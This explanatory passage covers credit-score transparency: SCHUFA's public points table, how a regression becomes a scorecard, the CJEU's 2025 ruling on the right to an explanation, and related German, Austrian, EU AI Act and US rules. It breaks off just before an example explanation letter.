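A more important difference is that nobody in the apartment or bicycle studies was the subject of the decision. Participants used a model's output as a bank official would when assessing someone else's loan application. Even in the admissions study, nobody was applying for a place. Only the students in the peer-grading study received a result that counted for them, and the information mattered mainly to those who were disappointed with their result. Averaging over people with nothing at stake could completely hide such an effect.

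A refused applicant, like the real consumers who complain about their credit scores, has a reason to study the numbers at length. The applicant also has only one case to check and knows its facts firsthand, which should make it easier to spot a wrong entry, such as a missed payment that never happened. This would not necessarily help with a flaw like the $350,000 bathroom, where every entry is correct and the problem is what the coefficient represents.

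## The German credit score that became a public table of points

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, introduced a new credit score and published the points behind it, so people can now work out their own score by adding up twelve numbers. SCHUFA sells scores to banks, phone companies and shops, which use them to judge whether a customer will pay. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, reports that SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, nearly the whole adult population. The readers of this table have something at stake, unlike the participants in the apartment and bicycle studies, because companies routinely check their credit when they open a bank account or sign a phone contract.

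The old system was much harder to follow. In heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a news report from before the launch, SCHUFA managers said the company had been using well over 50 scores. Six were for whole industries, and others were for particular transactions or single business customers. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide from a bank that already uses the new score, says the old system used about 250 data points. People who asked SCHUFA for their own record saw a "basic score", a weighted average that chief executive Tanja Birkholz conceded "does not actually play a role" in decisions, so refused customers saw a number the lender hadn't used. SCHUFA promises that people and companies see the same number under the new system, and calls the new score the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

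### The twelve criteria

SCHUFA describes each criterion on a separate web page, with the points and a short reason. Nine of them work like this:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (recently settled default) | 264 (none on record) |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
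| Credit inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Time at current address | 0 (under 7 months) | 94 (20 years or more) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under 6 months) | 81 (15 years or more) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under 3 months) | 69 (20 years or more) |
| Real estate loan or guarantee | 0 (none) | 55 (has one) |
| Identity check | 0 (none reported) | 38 (reported) |
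| Status of instalment loans | 0 (still open, or ended badly) | 19 (repaid in full) |

The other three are the age of the newest credit line (up to 36 points), the number of instalment loans in the past 12 months (up to 66) and the longest remaining term of a loan (up to 61). These figures come from Expatica, a guide for foreigners living in Germany. With them, the twelve maximums add up to 999, the top of SCHUFA's scale, which starts at 100.

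The criterion for payment defaults carries the most points, up to 264. SCHUFA gives no score to someone with an unpaid default and only tells the inquiring company that the default exists. Once the person has paid, they get 100 points on this criterion, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. After three years SCHUFA deletes the entry, and the person gets all 264 points.

Some of the steps are less obvious. SCHUFA gives 24 points to someone who has no credit card, because there is no credit risk, but 0 to someone who got their first card less than six months ago. After a year that person has 23 points, one fewer than if they had never had a card. Cardholders get more than 24 points only after that, with 59 after five years. Applying for the card also lowers the score, because SCHUFA gives 117 points for no account or card inquiries, 82 for one and 44 for two.

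Several criteria reward people for having kept the same arrangements for a long time. Take an invented 22-year-old who has always paid on time, opened a current account at 18, has no credit card or loans, and moved eight months ago. SCHUFA's tables give:

264 (no defaults) + 117 (no account or card inquiries) + 99 (at most one other inquiry) + 6 (address) + 24 (no credit card) + 23 (account four years old) + 38 (identity checked) + 0 (no real estate loan) + 9 (no instalment loan) = 580

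Even with the maximum points on the other three criteria, this person would reach only 743 out of 999. Someone with the longest possible history at one address, with one bank and with one credit card gets 191 more points on those three criteria, which is more than a person loses for a freshly settled default.

### How a regression becomes a table of points

According to the heise online report, SCHUFA planned to keep using logistic regression, the kind of model in the loan example, for the new score. Turning such a model into a scorecard, a table that gives points for each answer and adds them up, mainly changes how the model is presented.

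The developer starts by grouping each feature's values into ranges, such as "under 2 years in the job" and "2 to 4 years". Each range then becomes a yes-or-no feature with its own coefficient. In the original loan formula, every extra year in the job had to add the same amount. With ranges, the amount can change a lot between one pair of neighbouring ranges and only a little between another, and "has no credit card" can have its own coefficient, which doesn't have to fit a straight line. A scorecard is therefore an additive model in which each feature's contribution changes in steps.

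The last step is to rescale the coefficients so that people can add them up without decimals. The developer decides how many points should double the odds of repayment. Suppose the choice is 20. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the log-odds, so one unit of log-odds is worth

20 / ln 2 = 28.9 points

and a coefficient of 0.8, the effect of one missed payment in the loan formula, is worth 0.8 × 28.9, or about 23 points. This scale is only an illustration and is not SCHUFA's.

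Here is the loan formula as a scorecard. To keep the two versions comparable, each range takes the original formula's value at one point inside it, such as 6 years for "5 to 9". In practice, these values would come from training. The least favourable range of each feature gets 0 points, so that no points are negative.

| Feature | Range and points | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 or more: 0 | 2: 23 | 1: 46 | None: 69 |
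| Years in job | Under 2: 0 | 2 to 4: 12 | 5 to 9: 35 | 10 or more: 58 |
| Debt as a percentage of income | Over 50%: 0 | 31 to 50%: 17 | 11 to 30%: 35 | 10% or less: 52 |

The refused applicant from the loan example, with 2 years in the job, 2 missed payments and debt at 40% of income, gets 12 + 23 + 17 = 52 points. An applicant with 0 points has log-odds of −3.2, so reaching the lender's cut-off, log-odds of 0, takes about 92 points. With no missed payments, the applicant would have had 98 points and the lender would have approved the loan, as in the original version.

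A scorecard like this easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability, since a person only has to look up a few numbers and add them. But it loses some detail, because everyone in the same range gets the same points. SCHUFA gives 6 points to someone who has lived at an address for a year and 30 days, and moves them into the next category the following day. The points for one criterion also can't depend on the answer to another, so a developer using a simple table can't make a recent move count against only people without a long banking history.

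The points are easy to read, but they are still coefficients. SCHUFA gives 55 points for a real estate loan, but taking out a mortgage doesn't make anyone more careful with money. SCHUFA explains that banks check these borrowers especially thoroughly and that they usually have stable finances. The mortgage is a sign that a bank has already checked and approved the person, much as an extra bathroom in the apartment model was a sign of a larger home.

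### Why SCHUFA did not choose a more complex model

Birkholz told reporters that SCHUFA would not use complex AI models because they would bring a further "loss of explainability". The company had already struggled to explain its simpler models. Andre Muhle, who heads its department for decision strategies, gave the example of someone applying for a credit card at a new bank. In the old scores, this could affect six factors, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest card and the number of bank contracts. Each factor was statistically significant, but its effect also depended on the others. When people asked how a new card would affect their score, SCHUFA could only say that it depended on the individual case.

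For the new score, the developers removed these interactions as far as possible, so that a card application would affect at most two or three factors. They also preferred features for which risk moves in only one direction, such as the number of instalment loans taken out in the past year, where every loan raises the risk. The number of bank contracts did not meet this condition, because up to five contracts carried no great risk but the sixth made the score worse.

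Muhle said that newer data alone would have made the score significantly better at predicting defaults. Dropping features that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, offset that gain, and SCHUFA expected the new score to be about as accurate as the old one. This forecast came from the company selling the score, before the model was final, although Muhle promised that outside scientists would assess the method.

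SCHUFA still uses some more complex models. It lists both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees among its current credit scoring methods, but doesn't say which scores use which. The published table comes from a regression, so the boosted trees are presumably used for older industry scores or in models made for single customers.

Those older scores still matter because most companies had not switched when SCHUFA last gave figures. About 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval first, so SCHUFA is allowing until the end of 2028 for the switch. Until then, many people will add up their points correctly and get a score that their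 own bank does not use. SCHUFA's promise that consumers and companies see the same score holds only for companies that have switched, and the plan never included the models for single customers.

### What the table leaves out

The table discloses the fitted model, or at least the part a person needs to reproduce a score. It does not disclose whose records SCHUFA used for training, from which years, or what counted as a default. These choices affect every number in the table. The previous industry scores, for example, dated from 2016 and used data from 2014, before small online loans and comparison websites became so common. Before the launch, SCHUFA gave business customers access to the complete algorithm if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

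The table also doesn't show why a criterion predicts default. SCHUFA says it gives points for living at one address for a long time because "the statistics show" a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who moved recently. That may well be true, but recent movers are also younger on average, more often tenants, and more likely to have just changed jobs or separated from a partner. The points don't show which of these explains the pattern. An expert could investigate this with the training data, but someone who has only the table has to trust SCHUFA.

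The table has no cut-off score for approval. SCHUFA points out that each company decides for itself whether to run a credit check and whether to conclude the deal, and banks combine the score with other data, such as income. A refused applicant therefore can't use the table to find the counterfactual they most need, which is what change would have led to approval. A customer with 695 points can work out that two fewer credit card applications would have raised the score, but not whether the bank would then have granted the loan.

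It is also hard to tell how much a difference in SCHUFA points matters. In the illustrative scorecard, 20 points double the odds of repayment, so a reader can work out that 40 points quadruple them. SCHUFA dropped percentages from its score "for the sake of clarity", and its tables don't show how many points double the odds. Someone with 695 points can see exactly how the score was added up, but not how likely a person with that score is to default.

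### What people believed before, and what they complained about afterwards

Before the change, most people in Germany misunderstood what went into the score. Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018), in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz*, cite a representative survey for the government's advisory council on consumer affairs, in which two out of three people wrongly thought that their occupation and wealth counted. They blamed the agencies for much of this ignorance, because a 2014 court ruling allowed SCHUFA to keep its method secret. They also noted that logistic regression is unintelligible to lay people and not always intuitive for specialists. An agency could instead calculate credit risk with simple tables, they wrote, as SCHUFA did eight years later.

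At the launch, Fiedler (2026) told insurance and finance brokers in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that customers could now calculate their own rating. A day later Fiedler was more doubtful. Data from the comparison website Verivox suggested that many people had never used their existing right to a free copy of their record, and that secrecy was therefore only part of the problem.

Some people who checked their score were dissatisfied. An analysis by vzbv covered cases that local consumer advice centres had recorded from March to May 2026. Several people reported that SCHUFA now gave them a worse rating although their finances hadn't changed. One had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable". Another complained that the new system had sharply lowered their rating a day after the old one had raised it. Some of these people knew SCHUFA had announced that the old and new scores are not directly comparable,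 but they still couldn't tell what had caused the change.

The published table isn't enough to answer that question, because it covers only one of the two models. To explain a drop between the old rating and the new one, SCHUFA would also have to disclose how the old score worked and show which features had counted for more. Some people wrote to ask, and vzbv reports that they got general descriptions of the procedure or no reply. One was told only that the score was correct and nothing could be changed.

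A second group of complaints came from people who had understood the table and objected to what was in it. One asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Another concluded from the credit card criterion that living on credit for longer earns a better score. Several disputed that people should lose points for switching to a cheaper bank, electricity supplier or phone company. A 22-year-old argued that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of being young as risk factors, and the invented example above suggests that this person had read the table correctly.

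One man had more than €300,000 in savings and no debts, and felt that his score of 695 was damaging him. Anyone who has read the twelve criteria can explain the score, because wealth is not one of them. Perhaps he still shared the belief that Gigerenzer and colleagues found in two thirds of the population, or perhaps he knew the rule and thought it was wrong. Publishing the table can correct that belief, but it can't resolve an objection to the rule itself.

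The table shows that length of residence counts towards the score, which seems to have given at least one person a reason to report an error, as advocates of transparency hope. The person noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong date for their current address and asked for a correction. SCHUFA didn't fix the error but asked for an official certificate of residence, which the person would have had to pay for, and didn't say where its date had come from.

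Advisers chose to write up these particularly striking cases, and vzbv says they allow no conclusions about how common such problems are. vzbv also campaigns for stricter rules on scoring. People who were content with their score or understood the table had no reason to visit an advice centre, so the complaints show what some people could not get from a public table but not how many others it helped.

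SCHUFA has published a reply to its critics. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for customers who lose points when they change contracts. Part of the difficulty is legal, because data protection rules can prevent SCHUFA from permanently counting a contract that the customer has ended. SCHUFA also says that it now counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, and that it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in the old bank score to about 20%. The published points are consistent with the 20% figure, since the two inquiry criteria together account for 216 of the 999 points. People who complain about losing points for inquiries may therefore be objecting to a penalty that was about twice as large under the old score, when nobody could see it.

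### What section 37a requires and bans

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026, eight months after the new score launched. Its wording is in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), the printed version of a consumer credit act that parliament passed in April. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. Section 37a makes an exception for scores that predict how someone will behave under a contract or whether they will pay, if the company meets certain conditions.

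On request, whoever produces the score must tell the person, in clear and simple language:

- which of their personal data and which criteria went into it
- the weighting of the criteria, and categories of criteria, that influence the score most
- how informative the particular score is
- which scores the company has produced, and who received them.

The company must keep this information for a year. The person can also contest a decision based on a score, put their own point of view and have a human being decide. (How intelligible an explanation has to be is a question on which the European Court of Justice has ruled.)

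Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 2018 that companies should disclose all the features and weights, while most members of the advisory council wanted only the essential ones disclosed. Gigerenzer's group warned that people would argue endlessly about which ones were essential. Section 37a falls between the two positions, since companies must name all the criteria they used but give weights only for those that influence the score most. SCHUFA's table gives the points for every step of all twelve criteria, which is more than the new law requires.

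The duty to disclose weightings is easy to meet for a scorecard, though even here "weighting" has more than one meaning. Payment defaults account for 264 of the 999 points, but everyone who has a score gets 100 of those. Only the other 164 distinguish one person from another, fewer than the 244 that depend on the age of someone's address, credit card and oldest bank contract. In boosted trees, no single number is the weight of a feature, so a company has to use a post-hoc method to produce one. Two companies could therefore both comply but give their customers very different kinds of information.

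A public table of points explains the third item on the list least well. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the legal affairs committee's report on the act, suggests that a company could make a score's informative value understandable by stating a Gini coefficient. In credit scoring, this measures how well a score ranks people who default below people who don't, from 0 for a ranking no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. It's a sensible figure for a regulator, and Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend it for checking quality. But few applicants could do much with it, because it describes the score's performance across everyone and is the same for a customer with 300 points as for one with 900. The committee's other suggestion, to compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population, is probably more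 useful.

The committee expected people to use the right to contest a score only about 20,000 times a year across roughly a dozen companies, and allowed 15 minutes of staff time for each case. By comparison, SCHUFA alone gives consumers about 3.7 million copies of their records a year.

Section 37a also bans certain data from scores altogether:

- sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin
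- age, sex and name
- personal data from the use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data.

Age is not one of SCHUFA's twelve criteria, but several of them depend on it. A 22-year-old, for example, can't have had a bank contract for 20 years. The ban covers age as an input and doesn't mention features that stand in for it. Measuring how closely the score follows age would require data on people's ages, as it would for years in the job in the loan formula.

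The ban on address data raises a more immediate problem, because SCHUFA gives up to 94 points for time at the current address. The act does not define "address data". On a narrow reading, the term covers only where someone lives, so SCHUFA could still count how long they have lived there. This reading fits the committee's reason for the ban, the risk of discrimination. A score based on someone's street or district can be lower because of their neighbours' debts, but length of residence reveals nothing about the district. On a broad reading, the term covers everything in an address record, including the move-in date, which SCHUFA needs to calculate length of residence.

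The committee's wording favours the broad reading. The old law allowed companies to use address data as long as a score didn't rest on it alone, and the committee thought this too easy to get around. It now considers any use of address data in scoring inadmissible "without exception", and the uses it says remain legal, such as writing to customers or checking addresses to prevent fraud, lie outside scoring. However, neither the act nor the report mentions length of residence, so a court or a data protection authority may have to decide whether the ban covers it. If SCHUFA had to drop the criterion, the maximum score would fall from 999 to 905 unless it redistributed the points. Anyone can see that this question arises because the criterion and its 94 points are public, whereas an outsider might not have known to ask it about the old scores.

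Section 37a also leaves a way around the bans, because it keeps the EU exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. The opposition party AfD objected in committee that people who want better loan terms will simply consent to the use of banned data.

### Does a public table invite gaming?

Companies often defend secret scores by arguing that people who knew the rules would change their behaviour just to score better. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that in credit this is usually desirable. If someone pays a bill promptly because a default would lower their score, both they and the lender benefit. The researchers argue that gaming becomes a problem when a score relies mainly on features that don't cause the outcome, as when a health insurer rewards people for joining a gym, whether or not they ever go.

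People can gain points on some of SCHUFA's criteria without becoming better able to pay. For example, SCHUFA adds 38 points as soon as a bank reports that it has checked someone's identity. The timing of inquiries alone can make a difference of up to 181 points, which is more than someone loses for a recently settled default. Someone who applies for three credit cards in three different months has 0 points left on one criterion, but would keep 82 by sending the same applications within 28 days. Four inquiries from shops and phone companies spread over a year leave 0 points on another criterion, but four within 28 days count as one and don't reduce the score.

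SCHUFA introduced the 28-day rule so that people could compare offers without losing points each time. But the rule also covers completed contracts, so it helps a person who takes all three cards just as much. SCHUFA doesn't treat this as cheating, and its tips for a better score include making applications within a limited period, taking one large loan instead of several small ones, and choosing products that one can keep for a long time.

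Most of the table is hard to exploit, because companies, not customers, report defaults, and nobody can make a bank contract older than it is. The more likely harm is that people who know the table will score better than equally reliable people who don't. If the Verivox data are right and many people take little interest in their records, a large number of people don't know the table.

Some people may also avoid sensible decisions to protect their points. In the vzbv cases, several people felt forced to consider their score before changing provider. Suppose someone's only bank contract is a 20-year-old current account, and they move to a cheaper bank. If the old contract no longer counts once it is closed, they lose 104 points, 69 for its age and 35 for the inquiry. Staying with the old bank doesn't mislead lenders, but the customer keeps paying higher fees. One complainant suspected that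 the credit card criterion mainly benefits the banks.

Secrecy would leave these penalties in place and prevent people from responding to them, or lead them to respond to the wrong things. Someone might, for example, wrongly believe that occupation and wealth counted. To find out whether gaming makes the score less accurate, SCHUFA has to compare its predictions with the defaults of people scored since March 2026, and all of their contracts are less than nine months old.

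## The Austrian credit refusal and what a court counts as an explanation

SCHUFA chose to publish its points, but most people who want to know why a score counted against them have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR doesn't define the phrase, so a company could take it to mean anything from one vague sentence to the complete formula. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled part of the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which began with an Austrian phone contract.

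### A refusal over €10 a month

The dispute in the CJEU's judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

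The company that calculated CK's credit score provided little more than the score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

Knowing that an agency gave each piece of someone's data equal weight explains almost nothing about their score. Suppose the agency gives age, address and sex a value from 0 to 10 each and takes the average. Someone with three 9s scores 9 and someone with three 2s scores 2, though the weighting is the same. The scores differ because of how the agency turned details such as an address into a 9 or a 2.

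In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The agency still gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in the city's administrative court. To enforce the ruling, this court had to write an order precise enough for everyone to tell whether the agency had complied. It appointed a university professor to work out what the order should contain.

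The duty to explain fell on the agency, although the phone operator had refused the contract. The CJEU had ruled in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily.

### What the expert wanted disclosed

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court, set out the expert's demands when it referred the case to the CJEU. The agency would have to give CK at least:

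- the data about her that it had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced her score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For each factor, the expert also wanted the lowest and highest possible values and the nearest points at which CK's value would have changed. In the scorecard version of the loan model, for example, an applicant with 2 years in the job would learn that this was worth 12 points on a range from 0 to 58, that less than 2 years would have been worth 0, and that 5 years would have been worth 35.

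All of this would let CK recalculate her score, but it would not prove that the agency had used the formula it disclosed. The expert therefore also wanted a list of at least 100 other people whom the agency had scored by the same method around the same time. The agency would have to document all of these cases, or at least 25 that the court picked, in as much detail as CK's. It would have to explain every score that the formula did not reproduce, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to its computer systems.

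A formula that reproduces a single score proves very little, though asking for more may sound excessive for a €10 phone contract. Suppose the lender in the loan example secretly starts everyone at 1.6 instead of 1.0, then subtracts 0.6 from anyone who lives in one district. The refused applicant lives there, so their starting value is still 1.0. The lender could disclose the original formula, which starts from 1.0 and doesn't mention the district, and it would give the applicant's exact score of −1.4. A comparison case would expose the lie, because someone from another district with the same job, debts and missed payments really scores −0.8, while the disclosed formula gives −1.4.

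### How the CJEU reached its answer

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ across the GDPR's official languages. The word used means "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The English and German words can mean both that a person can understand the information and that it has a certain value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other (paragraphs 40 and 41). For "logic", they drew on the Czech and Polish versions, which refer to procedure and principles. They concluded, based on the wording alone, that the right covers all relevant information about how a company used someone's data to get a result (paragraph 43).

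The expert's whole list could fit that description. But Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to inform people concisely and in plain language, and the judges held that this applies to automated decisions too (paragraphs 48 to 50).

The judges then considered the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people give their view of certain automated decisions and contest them, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons (paragraphs 55 and 56). The judges therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and what result it produced (paragraph 57). The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58), so a general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough.

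Paragraph 59 matters most for model transparency. A company can't meet its duty merely by sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complicated model doesn't excuse the company from explaining (paragraph 61), so an agency that uses boosted trees owes people an intelligible explanation just as much as one that uses a scorecard.

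Paragraph 61 also requires the company to make clear which of the person's data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is the more natural reading of a right to learn about procedure and principles.

In paragraph 62, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation of a credit profile adequate if it told the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual statement, although the judges didn't use the term. They left the decision to the Vienna court and didn't say how many such statements a company must give or who chooses them.

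The two answers partly overlap. The expert's intervals would also have shown CK which changes in her data mattered, and the ruling doesn't forbid a company from attaching the formula to a readable explanation. The judges probably used "complex" to mean formulas much harder to read than a short table of points like SCHUFA's. But they clearly disagreed with the expert's view that a company must disclose the formula as part of the minimum explanation.

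### Who checks that the explanation is true?

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien had a good reason for wanting the formula. It argued that a right to information must be a right to true information, and that this right is useless if the person can't find out whether the company is telling the truth. In CK's case, it thought the agency's account was very probably false, because the agency said her credit was especially good while the phone operator had concluded the opposite.

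The CJEU gave only a partial answer. People can use the general right to see their personal data to check whether the data are correct (paragraph 63). CK could use that right to discover that the agency had the wrong address for her, but not whether her address had counted against her. The judges were more helpful about the contradiction in her own case. If the agency had sent the phone operator a different profile, she was entitled to see it, and the agency had to explain why it differed from the score it had given her (paragraphs 64 and 65).

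Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret, and the Vienna court reported that companies routinely used this rule to give little or no answer to requests. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance for every case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76).

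This gives the formula to an intermediary who may be able to understand it, and it prevents a company from settling the matter just by calling the formula secret. Antunes, a lawyer at the intellectual property firm Inventa, similarly argues in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (2025) that laws that automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure should be revised.

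The procedure still leaves a gap, because it starts only when a company claims that something is secret or concerns third parties. The lender with the hidden district rule doesn't need to claim that. It can tell the applicant, "With no missed payments, we would have approved you." This is true even under the real formula, which would then give +0.2. The applicant can't run the model on other cases and, since nothing looks wrong, has little reason to complain. CK's case came to light because the agency's account contradicted the refusal, but a company that lies consistently would produce no such contradiction.

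The CJEU also did not tell the authority or court to test the explanation against the model. The Vienna court had asked whether they should independently check that the company's information is correct, but the CJEU's answer covered only the weighing of interests. A data protection authority can demand any information it needs for its work, so it could ask for the comparison cases that the expert wanted, but this ruling doesn't require it to.

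### What happened in Vienna and elsewhere

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, so the court in Vienna still had to rule on the enforcement order. Within two weeks, the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for credit agencies, warning that the ruling set a high standard. It said that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the explanation had to deal with the individual's own case. Agencies that claimed trade secrecy might have to show the regulator the information in question, and the regulator could fine those that failed to inform people or to cooperate.

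In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another customer's complaint. The agency was apparently the same as CK's, since both had merged with another company on the same day. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a report from a marketing news site, the agency had sent the customer a three-page reply in 2018 and denied making automated decisions. It emerged only during the court case that the agency had sent companies two scores for this person, 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2, both meaning very good credit. The agency claimed trade secrecy but never submitted the supposedly secret information, despite repeated requests from the court. The judges gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

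German courts have had to decide how much detail an explanation needs. The regional court in Bayreuth, LG Bayreuth (2025), held in April 2025 that an agency must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy did not prevent this. This is close to what the Vienna expert wanted.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked for something a little different in November 2025. As PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports, a bank had refused someone a €5,000 loan after SCHUFA supplied a score of 85.96%. The bank regarded this as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no negative entries about the person. The judges said that SCHUFA must:

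- identify the data it actually used and explain why they help to predict repayment
- rank them, starting with the one that affected the score most
- explain how changes in the data would alter the score
- explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk.

SCHUFA could keep its formula, exact coefficients and comparison groups to itself. The court's list is the most practical specification any of these courts has given. The fourth item is especially useful because most people would think 85.96% is a good score. The court allowed an appeal, and the judgment directly concerns only the regulator in the state of Hesse.

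Law firms have also read the CJEU's ruling differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) tells clients that companies must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 59 of the ruling, unless it means information about a formula rather than the formula itself. The Austrian regulator's reading fits the judgment better.

Regulators have also acted against companies that refuse people automatically. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. The supplier had relied on a score from the agency KSV1870. The privacy group noyb (2025), which supported the complaint, reports that the regulator found the automated rating unlawful and required both companies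 to explain their decisions comprehensibly. *ETid 2892* (2025), an Enforcement Tracker entry, records that the Hamburg regulator fined a finance company €492,000 in September 2025. The company's system had rejected credit applicants with good scores, and the company then failed to answer them adequately when they asked why.

Austria's highest administrative court has since narrowed the right in one respect. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a judgment in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in 2019. The lower court had found that such a score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice, but it had not established that anyone had made such a decision about this man. The possibility alone was not enough. The Munich appeal court ruled similarly in OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes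 Scoring* (2025), rejecting a claim against scoring because the claimant had not shown a decision that rested on the score. People therefore can't count on this right to find out how an agency would rate them before they apply for anything, whereas anyone can look up SCHUFA's points in advance.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided a second case on the same day, about the general statistics used to calculate a score. A man wanted to see them because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court held that such statistics are not his personal data, even though the score they helped produce is. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the judges left open whether an agency must disclose them when it explains the logic of a decision. Disclosure could matter a great deal if an agency rates someone by the default rate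 in their district, because "we used your address" identifies the personal data but omits the rate that lowered the score.

### Different information for the user and the person affected

The GDPR uses one phrase for all the information a person is entitled to. The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate articles for the information a company needs to use a model and the information the affected person needs. Both articles cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which the Act lists as high-risk, although lawyers dispute whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI.

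Article 13 is about the company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. A bank official might learn from the loan model's instructions that a score of 0 means a 50% probability of repayment, that the model predicts missed payments over a fixed period, and that it is unreliable for self-employed people. The official needs this information, but it doesn't explain to the applicant why the bank refused.

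Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision need not be fully automated, so this right could help someone whose application a bank official rejected after looking at the score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a case like CK's would probably still fall under the GDPR.

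The amendments to the Act agreed in 2026 postponed Article 13 but left Article 86 at its original date of 2 August 2026. Article 13 was also due to apply from that date, but now applies from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. However, the amendments also postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right to an explanation in Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

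US law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not to disclose the model they used. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also allows the lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence," without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A US notice can therefore tell people less than the CJEU would require, since it need not mention what would have changed the result.

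The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 telling lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It has since moved away from issuing such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any circular.

### Three letters to the same applicant

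If the refused applicant in the loan example asked for an explanation, the lender could answer by disclosing its whole model:

> We calculated your score as 1.0 + 0.2 × years in job − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt as a percentage of income. The score is the log-odds of repayment. Your score was −1.4, and our cut-off is 0.

The formula is complete and accurate, but it would probably fail as an explanation under paragraph 59 because it leaves the applicant to work out the reason. The lender could at least argue that a formula with only three features isn't complex. It couldn't make that argument for a formula with 250 features, or for a sentence saying that the lender had given all three features equal weight.

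The following letter should pass:

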